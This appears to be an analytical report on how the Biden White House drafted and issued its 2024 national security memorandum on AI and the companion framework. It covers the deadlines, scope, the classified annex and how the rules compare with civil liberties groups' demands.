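Bitar told Nakashima that the drafters were building on agencies' existing safeguards. His example was the Defense Department, where there had been "an intense amount of work over the last few years". When she asked which uses of AI the memorandum might prohibit, he referred her to the department's published directives. Section 4.8 required the drafters to consider such rules. Starting from them also saved time and argument, because the largest agency in the process would find much of the text familiar. The framework that Biden's officials published with the memorandum kept one of the directives, 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, as a requirement.

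The Defense Department's rules would not have suited every agency. A military command choosing targets and an aid agency summarising reports on a drought do very different work and run their software on different computer systems. Bitar wanted a "flexible enough governance structure" to let each agency work in its own way, but also "a standardized approach to how they are evaluating risk", including whether to prohibit certain uses.

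Common standards also had a practical justification. Bitar worried about "silos", in which each agency builds or buys AI that the others cannot use. The newest models made this problem worse because they cost much more to train and run than the older, narrower tools, as Sullivan explained in his speech. He said the administration was therefore pushing agencies to share computing resources.

The drafters wanted agencies to keep older AI that worked. Chhabra said that defence and intelligence bodies had been pioneers in "bespoke" AI, built for a particular job, and should keep it where it made sense and held down costs. He wanted them to know what the newer systems could do before deciding.

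Bitar qualified nearly all of this, saying that the guidance would be standardised "to the extent possible" and that the drafters would create an "increasingly" standardised approach. When so many agencies are involved, qualifiers like these usually reflect disagreements among them.

### Writing for the public

Section 4.8 did not require most of the memorandum to be public, but Bitar told Nakashima that it would be unclassified "to the greatest extent possible", with a classified portion for some of the work expected of agencies. He explained that the drafters wanted to speak "to many audiences at once".

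He did not say which audiences, but CSIS suggested four: federal agencies and their staff, American AI companies, allies, and adversaries such as China and Russia. The reason for including companies is the easiest to understand, because a firm deciding whether to build products for the intelligence agencies cannot plan around a policy it isn't allowed to read.

When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it mainly cited China's military use of the chips, especially for weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this did not fully explain such a large change in policy. CSIS argued that the memorandum finally gave them the fuller explanation, which was the strategic importance of frontier AI. At the December event, Gregory Allen, who directs the institute's AI centre, suggested to Buchanan that the earlier controls would have been easier to explain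 if they had come with a preamble like the memorandum's.

Buchanan was not convinced. "Maybe," he said, adding that he would not look to dense export regulations for an explanation of policy. Sullivan had given a speech on the subject shortly before the 2022 controls, and Japan and the Netherlands later adopted their own restrictions. The memorandum may have helped allies understand American policy, but there is little reason to think the drafters published it for that purpose.

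### Experiments and the fear of surprise

Chhabra worried most about what he called "strategic surprise", the possibility that American forces or spies might discover during a battle or an operation that an adversary had become much more capable by adopting AI faster. Officials mentioned China more often than any other rival.

Chhabra argued in the June conversation that companies get constant feedback, because one that ignores a useful technology soon loses customers to a competitor. A defence or intelligence agency can only partly see the work of the foreign agencies it competes with, so it may not learn that it has fallen behind until a crisis. He thought the White House had to supply the pressure that agencies lacked by "pushing on the experimentation now".

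Bitar described three ways for the government to guard against surprise. Agencies needed staff who understood the technology and talked to the companies developing it. They also had to try out AI in their own work and see what succeeded. Finally, the government had to collect intelligence on what other countries were doing, which he said he could "speak less about". Bitar listed slow security clearances, slow hiring and low pay as obstacles to getting the necessary staff. He expected that the memorandum could only begin to deal with these problems and that Congress would eventually have to help.

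Buchanan illustrated the danger with the history of the tank. He told ChinaTalk that Britain and France invented it during the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it and overran much of Europe in the Second. He was "deathly afraid" that American companies would invent the decisive AI systems and other countries would put them to better military use. The comparison helps explain his thinking, but he made it more than a year after the signing and did not say that the drafters had used it.

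One objection to rapid adoption is that agencies will adopt tools that don't work. An analyst from the military's Indo-Pacific Command asked in June how the government would avoid misleading results, particularly with foreign languages and cultures. Bitar answered that AI would have to meet the intelligence agencies' existing standards for analysis and that analysts must not use it "as a crutch". The October officials were asked a similar question about false positives and invented facts, and said experiments were part of the solution because they would show which systems suited which missions. This is reasonable if agencies run the experiments on work where mistakes do little harm. But the drafters also wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, and that aim conflicts with testing whenever an experiment shows that a system works poorly.

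The officials hoped that clear rules would ease the conflict. On the October call, one of them said the administration had seen a "paradoxical" pattern in which agencies experimented less when law and policy were unclear. Restrictions would therefore speed up adoption by telling people what they were allowed to do. CSIS found this believable because officials in a large bureaucracy avoid anything that might break a rule they don't know about. Buchanan gave the example of railways, saying that companies and the government agreed on safety standards after many early accidents, and that trains then ran faster and crashed less.

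Nobody on the call gave an example of an agency that had held back because the rules were unclear and moved ahead once they were settled, though the theory is sensible. Gavoor said some civilian agencies were struggling to balance two instructions in OMB's guidance, which were to get comfortable with AI and to test it heavily for flaws. Rules can remove uncertainty but still give agencies a new reason for caution if they require a lot of work.

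### A separate document for the rules on use

Bitar told Nakashima that the drafters wanted the memorandum to be "future-proofed to the extent possible", with a structure that could adapt as the technology changed. Sullivan explained in October that this was so difficult because the experts he asked disagreed about what to expect next. Some predicted that AI would keep improving exponentially and transform the world within the decade. Others thought that progress had slowed or soon would, and that the important work was applying existing systems. He felt he had to prepare the government for both possibilities and everything in between.

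The drafters dealt with this partly by putting the detailed rules on agencies' use of AI in the framework, a companion document with its own procedure for updates. CSIS reported that the two were separated partly because the framework is easier to amend than the memorandum. Gavoor described the memorandum as a statement of doctrine and the framework as "somewhat modular", so that officials could revise one part without reopening the rest. An official on the October call said they had tried to set it up to allow changes "in real time". Sullivan promised regular updates to cover new capabilities and legal issues that had not yet emerged.

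It is not clear when the drafters chose this arrangement. In June, Bitar spoke of a memorandum with an unclassified part and a classified part but did not mention a companion document. The drafters may have made the decision over the summer, or Bitar may not have been ready to announce it.

Separating the framework from the memorandum had another benefit. The memorandum is mainly about frontier models, and CSIS noted that it mostly ignores the kinds of AI that agencies had adopted between 2012 and 2022, such as face recognition. Buchanan defended this focus, saying the drafters wanted agencies to keep up with what the text describes as a "paradigm shift within the AI field". But a document written around one generation of technology can age quickly, which is a problem if it is meant to be future-proof. Because the framework covers all kinds of AI, a wrong guess about frontier models would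 do less damage to the rules on use than to the strategy.

The drawback is that making a rule easier to amend also makes it easier to weaken. Bitar and Sullivan described updates as a way to keep up with technology, and they were probably sincere. But later officials who found a safeguard inconvenient could use the same procedure to loosen it, with less effort than if it were in a memorandum that only the President could change.

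### NSC-68 and the early Cold War

Government officials told CSIS that some early American strategy documents on nuclear and space technology were a "direct inspiration" for the memorandum. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a huge build-up of nuclear and conventional arms after the Soviet Union developed an atomic bomb. A small team of State and Defense Department officials under the diplomat Paul Nitze wrote it, and it remained secret until 1975.

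CSIS admitted that the analogy to NSC-68 was imperfect, because the memorandum does not call for a massive arms build-up. It took the comparison mainly as a sign of how important the administration thought the memorandum was. The drafting also differed, since a truly small group wrote NSC-68 and did not need to consider how companies or allies would react.

When Allen raised NSC-68 and the early papers on space at the December event, Buchanan said, "We will not put ourselves in that category," though he agreed that the memorandum treats AI as a technology on a par with those earlier ones. He emphasised that the funding was different. The Defense Department, and to some degree the intelligence community, had paid to develop nuclear weapons, space technology, radar and the early internet, so the government understood these technologies and could shape them. Private companies were paying for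 frontier AI, and Buchanan said the government had "very little control" over what they released.

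## The 270-day deadline and the October signature

Sullivan and Reed had until 26 July 2024 to submit the proposed memorandum to Biden, and the White House confirmed that day that he had received it. He signed it 90 days later, on 24 October. The order set no deadline for his signature, but the administration had forecast in June that the memorandum would come out in the summer, and it missed that target.

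### Counting the days

The 270 days ran from 30 October 2023, when Biden signed the order. With 31 October as the first day, the deadline was Friday 26 July 2024. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which kept a public tracker of the order's tasks, arrived at the same date.

| Date | Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 0 | Biden signs the order |
| 28 March 2024 | 150 | OMB issues its guidance, M-24-10 |
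| 24 June 2024 | 238 | Bitar forecasts the memorandum for "this summer" |
| 26 July 2024 | 270 | Deadline for the proposal; the White House confirms that Biden has it |
| 22 September 2024 | 328 | Summer ends |
| 24 October 2024 | 360 | Biden signs the memorandum, and the White House publishes most of it |
| 30 October 2024 | 366 | The White House announces that agencies met every first-year deadline |

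The wait for Biden's signature lasted 90 days, a third of the time allowed for drafting. It extended the period when ordinary government AI had new rules and national security systems did not. The order's deadlines put the proposed memorandum 120 days after OMB's guidance, but the signed memorandum came 210 days after it.

### The evidence for delivery in July

On the day of the deadline, the White House published a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). According to it, federal agencies had reported completing "all of the 270-day actions" on schedule, as they had every earlier task. The fact sheet lists 19 achievements, from new patent guidance to a United Nations resolution, but not the memorandum.

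So the general claim may not have covered the memorandum. Section 4.8 assigned it to two White House officials, Sullivan and Reed, whom the term "federal agencies" would not normally include. The fact sheet ended with a table of completed activities that might have settled the question, but the table is missing from the text of the White House's archived page.

MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, probably preserves part of it. Its article on the announcement states that the National Security Council had "delivered to the president" the first national security memorandum on AI, in line with the 270-day directive. The article names no source. But it also counts 17 completed directives and mentions that the Department of Veterans Affairs had finished its AI competitions more than three months early, and neither detail appears in the rest of the fact sheet. A White House fact sheet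 from January had listed completed actions beside their deadlines, as Stanford HAI noted at the time. A similar table in July would have let MeriTalk's reporter work out which agencies finished early. If so, the article repeats what the White House published and doesn't independently confirm the delivery.

The best evidence comes from FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments, as agencies meet more*. A White House spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that the memorandum had gone to the President and that its unclassified portions would become public, but gave no release date. This is still the administration's own account, but it specifically addresses the memorandum and was given on the day of the deadline.

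Biden also met senior staff that Friday for a briefing on AI. FedScoop, citing the White House press pool, reported that Sullivan and Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director, took part. According to a four-sentence summary from the White House (2024), they discussed national security issues related to AI and Biden reviewed progress on the order. The summary does not mention the memorandum, though the briefing would have been a natural occasion for Sullivan to present the proposal.

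There is little reason to doubt that Biden received a document on time, but it is hard to know how finished it was because the White House never published the July text. A polished document awaiting only a signature would have met the deadline, and so would a rough one with important questions still open. FedScoop listed "the completion of a national security memo" among the day's results, which could easily have led readers to think the policy was settled, but the document was a nonbinding proposal until Biden signed it.

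### What the White House counted as complete

The White House was fairly generous in what it counted as complete. The order required the Commerce Department to "establish appropriate guidelines" for red-teaming AI models. On 26 July, the department's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, released guidelines that covered the subject. They were an initial public draft, open for comment until 9 September (Inside Global Tech, *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order*, 2024). The White House still listed them first among its completed actions.

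Other completed work was not yet public. A Commerce Department spokesperson told FedScoop that the department's report on AI models with widely available weights had reached the White House and would probably be published within a week. FedScoop could not find guidance from the government's Chief Data Officers Council on the security risks of releasing data for AI training, although the White House had marked it complete. The White House had good grounds for calling at least the report and the memorandum complete, since the order required only that they reach the President.

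Whether a requirement counted as implemented could depend on the standard of evidence. The Stanford HAI tracker recorded separately what the White House claimed, what the responsible agency claimed and what outsiders could verify. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report their safety tests. The tracker listed this as "implemented" based on the White House's account but only "in progress" based on the public evidence, partly because the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

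They last updated their findings on 18 June 2024, more than five weeks before the deadline, so they never assessed the claim about the memorandum. They would have had trouble confirming it, because their method required public evidence separate from the White House's fact sheets, and a confidential draft leaves very little.

The administration also had a political reason to report that it had met its deadlines. Axios pointed out in July that repealing the order would be much harder if agencies finished most of its tasks before a possible Trump administration. This is a reason to prefer the spokesperson's specific confirmation to the general announcement of success, though it doesn't make the claim about the memorandum false.

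### The forecast of a summer release

According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Bitar gave his forecast after Nakashima said that the memorandum was supposed to come out "any day now" and asked whether the 270-day deadline was this week or next. The deadline was 32 days away. Bitar replied, "Soon. I think our lawyers told us that we can say this summer," and the audience laughed.

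Taken literally, his answer was about the deadline, which fell in the summer and which the White House says it met. He added a little later that the drafters were "driving very hard" to finish in time and had "every expectation" of doing so. But Export Compliance Daily understood "this summer" as a forecast of publication, and noted separately that the memorandum was due to the President the following month.

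The newsletter's reading is more likely, because officials would hardly need their lawyers' permission to mention a deadline published in the Federal Register, but they might well need it to predict when a president will release a document. On this reading the forecast was wrong, as the memorandum came out 32 days after the end of summer.

The White House had become more cautious by 26 July, when its spokesperson promised publication without naming even a season. The memorandum then attracted little attention for a while. On 12 August, Inside Global Tech, a blog by Covington's lawyers, reviewed the 270-day actions and did not include the memorandum, but the lawyers expected more AI announcements as the order's first anniversary approached in October.

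### Ninety days without an explanation

The White House gave no public reason for the gap between July and October. None of the four reporters who asked questions on its 23 October press call raised the gap; they asked about autonomous weapons, voluntary commitments by companies, unreliable commercial tools, export controls and the limits on agencies' use of AI. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* and DefenseScoop's *New White House directive prods DOD, intelligence agencies to move faster*, which covered the release, don't explain it either.

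Agencies were probably still negotiating. An official on the press call described "a policy process over the last year or so" to complete the memorandum. That phrase fits work that continued into the autumn better than a text that was ready after nine months, although "or so" makes the timing imprecise. Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) quotes Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a Pentagon post covering military uses of AI. Horowitz said the memorandum's tasks and deadlines reflected in-depth discussions among agencies "going back several months". Counting back from late October, that period includes the summer, but it could also include the spring, before the proposal went to Biden.

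The memorandum gave some agencies tasks due within 30 days, so they had good reason to negotiate its wording and deadlines. Officials also had to agree on the framework, and if they decided only during the summer to make it a separate document, that could explain much of the delay. The classified portion is a weaker explanation, because Bitar was already planning for one in June.

One task in the signed text may date from after the July deadline. The memorandum directs the AI Safety Institute to pursue voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. FedScoop connected this task with the testing agreements that the institute had already made with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were announced in late August 2024. The drafters may have added or changed the task once they knew that the two companies would cooperate. But the July proposal could equally have included it as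 an aim, since talks with the companies must have begun before the agreements were signed.

Politics could also have affected the date. Kamala Harris had just become the presumptive Democratic nominee when the proposal reached Biden, and he signed the memorandum 12 days before the presidential election. The release came six days before the order's first anniversary, in time for the White House to list it among that year's achievements. No official has said that the election or the anniversary influenced the timing, and an administration that wanted political credit could have published the memorandum in August.

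Biden's earlier cybersecurity memorandum took eight months from order to signature, and the AI memorandum took almost twelve. The AI memorandum covered many more subjects, so the comparison is weak evidence of how efficiently anyone worked.

The delay mattered in practice because the memorandum's deadlines ran from the date of signature. Roll Call reported, for example, that the National Security Agency had until February 2025 to develop classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. If Biden had signed in July and allowed the same time, the agency would have had to finish in November 2024, while he was still in office.

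### More than one hundred actions on schedule

On 30 October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had "completed on schedule each action" the order required in its first year, "more than one hundred in all". It listed the memorandum, signed six days earlier, among the most significant accomplishments. The memorandum's deadline was 26 July, so its October signing seems inconsistent with the claim that every action was on schedule.

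The two statements are compatible if the scheduled action was the submission to Biden, which Sullivan and Reed completed in July by the White House's account. The order set no date for the signature and publication that followed in October. The announcement does not explain this distinction, and blurs it by describing the accomplishment as having "issued" the memorandum.

The total is also limited to tasks due within the first year. The National Science Foundation's four new research institutes were not yet due, because the order allowed 540 days for them, though the White House reported two as established. If the White House applied the same standard as in July, the hundred or so actions it counted as complete included drafts still open for comment and reports that the public had not seen.

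## How the signed memorandum compares with what the order asked for

In the memorandum's first sentence, Biden wrote that it "fulfills the directive set forth in subsection 4.8" of the order. Strictly speaking, Sullivan and Reed had already carried out that directive in July by submitting a proposal, so the sentence makes more sense as a claim that the signed text covers what Section 4.8 required it to cover. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, accept the claim without testing it.

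Every requirement in Section 4.8 of the order has a matching provision in the signed memorandum, but two of these provisions are narrower than the order's wording, and only part of a third is public. Much of the rest of the memorandum covers subjects that Section 4.8 doesn't mention.

### The structure of NSM-25

The published text has eight sections and fills 21 pages in the official compilation of presidential documents. CSIS described it as nearly 40 pages long, presumably in a different layout. Section 1 explains why AI matters to national security. Section 2 sets three objectives: the United States should lead the world in developing safe AI, use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and help build international rules.

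The next three sections address these objectives in turn. Section 3 is about the American AI industry, including its workers, computing power, protection from spies and safety testing. Section 4 is about the government's own use of AI, and Section 5 is about diplomacy. Section 6 covers coordination and reports, and the last two sections contain definitions and standard legal provisions.

Section 4 is the closest to what Biden requested in 2023, and it takes up about seven pages. Section 3 takes up about eight.

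Biden addressed the memorandum to 26 officials, including Sullivan and the White House chief of staff but not Reed. Its deadlines ranged from 30 days, for a working group on buying AI, to 540 days, for guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer. Seven departments and offices had to report to the President on their progress every year for at least five years.

### Each requirement and its answer

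The table sets the requirements of Section 4.8, in the wording that the Federal Register (2023) printed, beside the provisions that answer them.

| Requirement in Section 4.8 | Main provisions in NSM-25 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Address the governance of AI in national security systems "or for military and intelligence purposes" | Section 4.2 and the framework | Good for national security systems, weaker for other military uses |
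| Take current governance efforts into account | The framework must follow OMB's guidance as closely as possible; it leaves autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 | Good |
| Outline actions for the Defense Department | Recommend changes to the rules for buying AI (210 days); study developing AI jointly with allies (150 days) | Good |
| Outline actions for the State Department | Write a strategy for international AI norms (120 days) | Good |
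| Outline actions for the intelligence community | Identify weak points in the AI supply chain (180 days); build classified tests of AI's use in cyberattacks (120 days) | Good |
| Part (a): give guidance on continued adoption | Section 4.1, on hiring, purchasing, legal reviews and shared systems | Good, though much of it orders further reviews |
| Part (a): direct specific risk practices for uses that may affect rights or safety | Section 4.2 lists minimum practices; the framework adds the detail | Partial, because only "high-impact" uses must follow them |
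| Part (b): direct actions against threatening foreign uses of AI | Section 3.2, some of the testing in Section 3.3, and a classified annex | Probably good, but the annex is secret |

The adoption provisions are long and practical. For example, the working group on purchasing had to suggest changes that would let companies without experienced contracting teams compete for government work. Agencies also had to look for ways to buy general-purpose systems together and share them. Gavoor told Frazier and colleagues that procurement was "the sleeper in all of this".

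Section 4.1 of the memorandum mainly tells agencies to review, revise and recommend, so it offered few immediate answers to an official who wanted to start using a new model the next morning. CSIS credited the White House with picking the right problems, but pointed out that people had long known about them and that agencies had struggled to fix them before. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri warned that agencies often resist reform and that the changes would need "a sustained push from the very top over many years".

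The governance provisions are narrower than Section 4.8 in two places, one of which concerns military AI outside national security systems. The risk rules apply to the intelligence agencies, and to other agencies only when they use AI as a component of a national security system. According to the copy of the framework in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), part of an online collection of AI policy documents, every federal use of AI falls under either OMB's guidance or the framework, which covers national security systems.

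An unclassified program that schedules aircraft repairs would therefore normally stay under OMB's rules, even though the Air Force uses it for a military purpose. This sensibly avoids two sets of rules for one program. It also means the words "for military and intelligence purposes" added very little.

The second difference is the threshold for safeguards. Section 4.8 required specific practices for uses of AI that "may affect" people's rights or safety. Biden's memorandum requires its minimum practices, such as testing, data quality checks and human oversight, only for "high-impact" uses. A use generally qualifies when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. A tool that helps an analyst sort through names, but carries little weight in decisions about them, might affect someone's rights without qualifying as high-impact.

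Biden did place a general duty on agency heads that covers such tools. He told them to monitor and reduce nine types of risk from their agencies' use of AI, including invasions of privacy, bias and staff relying too heavily on a system's answers. But Section 4.8 of the order had called for specific practices.

The memorandum also drops the phrase "in appropriate contexts", which had limited the order's protection of foreigners. It refers to human rights, civil liberties and privacy, mostly without specifying whose. The framework is more precise about the activities that OMB already presumed to be risky, which count as high-impact if they take place in the United States, affect US persons or bear on immigration. These criteria cover activities affecting foreigners in the United States. Activities that affect only foreigners abroad and don't bear on immigration would have to meet the general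 definition or fall into another of the framework's categories, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist.

### Adversaries and the classified annex

Outsiders can't fully check how the memorandum addressed part (b), on foreign uses of AI, because its annex is classified. Biden wrote that the annex covers "additional sensitive national security issues", including ways of countering adversaries' use of AI. An official on the White House press call said that it "primarily addresses adversary threats".

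The annex contains orders as well as analysis. In Section 6, Biden required agencies to report what they had done about their "taskings" in the memorandum, including those in the annex. The published text does not show how many secret tasks there were or which agencies received them.

The annex may also deal with export controls. When a reporter asked whether the memorandum covered them, an official replied that it emphasised, at a high level, the importance of keeping the controls and adapting to attempts to evade them. The published text does not use the term "export controls". Gavoor, who had not seen the annex, said he understood it to relate to them. Together, the two remarks make this likely, but the official could have been loosely describing the public passages on protecting technology.

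The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the memorandum is another reason to suspect that the annex matters. It claims the memorandum makes collecting intelligence on rivals' operations against American AI companies "a top-tier intelligence priority". In the public text, Biden only told the NSC staff and the Director of National Intelligence's office to review the government's intelligence priorities within 90 days and recommend changes. Either the annex went further or the White House announced the review's result before the review had begun.

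Part (b) had so few specific requirements that the public provisions alone might have met them. Keeping this material secret is also fairly normal. Trump's replacement for the memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for a classified annex too.

### Subjects that Section 4.8 did not mention

Frazier noticed the day after the release that the memorandum went well beyond the Pentagon and included industrial policy, energy policy and procurement law. The title is just as broad. Of the three aims it lists, only the second, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Fulfill National Security Objectives", closely matches Section 4.8.

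Biden's first objective was to keep the American lead in developing AI, regardless of who used it. He told the National Economic Council, the White House office for economic policy, to assess the private AI industry's advantages in areas such as chips, capital, skilled workers and electricity, and to recommend policies to protect them.

The memorandum made skilled immigration "a national security priority". It required the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to help quickly bring in foreigners with expertise in AI and related fields such as chip design.

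The memorandum required the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for computing facilities, clean power plants and transmission lines. CSIS read the word "coordinate" as an admission that much of the authority belongs to Congress and to state and local governments. Biden cited the memorandum in a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure.

The memorandum also extended government protection against espionage to AI companies. For instance, it required the federal committee that reviews foreign investments in American businesses to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or to the weights of a powerful model.

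The AI Safety Institute became the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary safety testing, and one official described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted eight deliverables for which the institute was wholly or partly responsible, all due within a year. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, thought the institute lacked the money and staff to complete them. Section 4.8 was mainly concerned with the government's own use of AI, but the institute's new role lay largely outside that area because Biden excluded it from evaluating AI that agencies might use for national security.

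The third objective is international governance. The State Department's strategy had to promote shared norms with allies, at the United Nations and in the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies. It also had to include advice on dealing with competitors.

Most of these subjects were missing from Section 4.8 but appeared elsewhere in the order. In Section 5.1, Biden had already told officials to speed up visas for AI specialists, and in the memorandum he described the new immigration task as "consistent with and additive to" the earlier ones. In Section 5.2, he had started the pilot of a national research resource that gives universities and others access to computing power and data, and the memorandum continued the pilot. The drafters seem to have treated the memorandum as a follow-up to the whole order.

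The memorandum also made some of the order's work more permanent. Caleb Withers of CNAS observed that the order included many one-time reports and initiatives, whereas the memorandum required "an enduring capability" for testing models before release.

### From military AI in general to frontier models

Section 4.8 of the order uses the term "AI" without distinguishing, for example, a chatbot from a program that identifies tanks in satellite images. The signed memorandum is mostly about frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI systems "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments.

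CSIS dated these models' sudden rise in importance to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Like earlier systems for recognising voices or steering vehicles, they use deep learning, a way of training large neural networks on data. Deep learning began to boom in 2012. The order also covered those older, narrower systems, but the memorandum contains little about them.

The memorandum's definition of a frontier model is relative, so a model stops qualifying when enough newer systems overtake it. The order's reporting requirement for AI companies used a fixed threshold of computing power, and a model that crossed it remained above it. The relative definition suited a document that the drafters wanted to last, but agencies would have to keep deciding which models qualified.

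The focus is strongest in the opening section and in the parts on industry and safety testing. In Section 1, Biden wrote that systems relying partly on a shared, general-purpose model may in future be better at many jobs now done by "individual bespoke tools." Parrish and colleagues took this to mean that agencies should stop using bespoke tools. The text doesn't go that far, and neither did Chhabra's remarks in June.

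Section 4.2 of the memorandum and the companion framework also apply to older AI, since neither is restricted to frontier models. For example, a face-recognition program inside a national security system had to meet the framework's requirements. The drafters therefore answered Section 4.8 of the order on the governance of older AI, mainly in the framework.

The narrower strategy left gaps in the memorandum's treatment of military AI. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, wrote that the memorandum did not specify which military applications the most advanced models would make possible, and that their uses in military decision-making and logistics were still largely unproven. It also left out smaller models and computing on board drones and other equipment, which had many uses. When a reporter on the press call brought up Maven, an AI targeting system that American forces were already using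 to support strikes in the Middle East, the officials referred to the framework, the Pentagon's weapons directive and an international declaration on military AI. Those documents were a better guide than the memorandum to the President's views on battlefield AI in 2024.

But there was a good argument for looking ahead. Withers estimated that by 2030 companies could be training models with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and thought it would be reckless not to prepare. His colleague Paul Scharre was more worried about how slowly the Pentagon was adopting AI. He wrote that if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones while the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector, the American lead "doesn't amount to much". Rules for systems that agencies already owned would have done little to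 help the Pentagon catch up.

The focus on frontier models also explains most of why the memorandum covers more than the order asked for. An agency can govern its face-recognition software without the White House having to consider visas or electricity supply. But frontier models came from a few private companies and, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a data analyst at CSET, needed orders of magnitude more computing power than earlier types of AI. Once the drafters decided that national security depended on these models, they had reasons to care about the companies' foreign engineers, chips and electricity supply, and about spies trying to steal their work.

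### Whether the drafters exceeded their mandate

One could argue that Sullivan and Reed's team went well beyond its instructions. Biden wanted an approach to "managing AI's security risks", and he required the memorandum to address AI in national security systems or for military and intelligence purposes. The memorandum also covers computing time for university researchers and assigns the President's Council of Economic Advisers a study of the labour market for AI specialists, neither of which fits that description. On this reading, the drafters were asked for rules on the government's use of AI and wrote a national AI strategy, with the rules in one section and a companion document.

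The case for the drafters rests on a later sentence in Section 4.8, which required actions by the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence community and "other relevant agencies" to address "the national security risks and potential benefits posed by AI". The sentence isn't limited to AI that the government itself uses. The words "In particular" then introduce parts (a) and (b), which suggests that these were a minimum the drafters could add to.

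This reading is stronger, but it supports some additions better than others. Protecting AI companies from spies fits easily, because a rival that steals a model can use it against the United States, which is what part (b) was about. The diplomatic strategy fits too, since Biden had asked for State Department actions without suggesting any. Faster permits for power lines fit less directly, because the argument is that more electricity allows more data centres, which produce better models, which give the military an advantage. The economic studies are at least as indirectly connected.

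The phrase "potential benefits" in Section 4.8 permitted a wide memorandum, but it is poor evidence that Biden had this one in mind in October 2023, because it could justify almost anything. Cheaper electricity, better schools and more mathematicians all help national security in some way. The section's other provisions read much more like a request to fill the gap that OMB's guidance left. The drafters probably decided what they wanted to write first, then found the phrase that permitted it.

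None of this affected the memorandum's validity. Section 4.8 told Sullivan and Reed what to propose, but it could not restrict what Biden signed. He could have issued the same text even if the order had never mentioned a memorandum, and his instructions on visas and power lines would have had the same authority, subject to existing law and congressional funding.

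## The rules on agencies' own use of AI, and what civil liberties groups had asked for

Civil liberties groups had concentrated on what limits Biden would put on the security agencies' own use of AI. Twelve organisations and three individuals set out the limits they wanted in an open letter to Sullivan and Reed, the Brennan Center's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories included the ACLU, the Brennan Center for Justice (a legal institute at New York University) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (a digital rights group). EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation that also signed, announced the letter on 23 July 2024, three days before the proposed memorandum was due.

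The White House published the detailed rules on 24 October 2024 in the memorandum's companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The rules met some of the letter's demands but did not provide the outside oversight the signatories wanted.

### The letter to Sullivan and Reed

The signatories worried about AI in decisions such as whom the government watches, searches at the border, puts on a watchlist or kills. They argued that agencies had never properly tested whether many of the programmes behind those decisions worked, even without AI. Above all, they asked the drafters to use OMB's guidance as the baseline.

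They also wanted independent oversight, arguing that the national security state should not "grade its own homework on AI". They suggested giving more power and money to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, or creating a similar body.

Finally, the civil liberties groups listed eight uses of AI that they wanted the government to ban or heavily restrict: mass surveillance, choosing targets for military strikes, emotion recognition, profiling and risk scoring, tracking constitutionally protected activity, predictive policing, social media monitoring, and immigration enforcement.

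| Demand in the letter | What the framework provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear governance structures | A chief AI officer and a governance board in each agency within 60 days | Met |
| Commitment to existing law on rights and war | Compliance with domestic law, humanitarian law and human rights law | Met |
| Risk standards that deal with bias | A duty to find and reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias | Met |
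| OMB's guidance as the baseline | Similar assessment, testing and monitoring, but no notice or appeal for the general public | Partly met |
| Ban or heavily restrict eight uses | Narrow bans on some, safeguards for most of the others | Partly met |
| Narrow, time-limited waivers | A one-year limit, but no cap on renewals | Partly met |
| Stronger internal privacy and civil liberties offices | A duty to train and fund them, but no power to block a use | Partly met |
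| Reports to Congress, the oversight board and the NSC | Full reports to the national security adviser, indirect and partial ones to the others | Partly met |
| Declassification reviews and unclassified summaries | Yearly waiver totals, and oversight reports that are public where secrecy rules allow | Partly met |
| Public disclosure of the systems covered and their uses | Inventories that agencies need not publish | Not met |
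| Independent outside oversight | None | Not met |
| Data collection limited to what a programme needs | An instruction to agencies to write their own data policies | Not met |

The demands that the framework met in full were the easiest to accept. Agencies had to obey the law anyway, and OMB already required civilian agencies to appoint chief AI officers and check for bias.

### The nine prohibited uses

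The framework contains nine bans, several of them weaker than the word "prohibited" suggests. Agencies cannot waive the bans, but the NSC's Deputies Committee can amend the list.

Two of the prohibitions forbid agencies from using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer, or to "unlawfully" disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion. An agency could not legally do those things without AI either. Another prohibition keeps a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It has some value as a public commitment, but Chhabra had already said at the Council on Foreign Relations in June that the principle was long-standing American policy, and that China had not agreed to it. When a reporter on the White House press call asked for examples of prohibited uses, an official cited the bans on suppressing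 speech and on removing humans from nuclear decisions, neither of which changed much.

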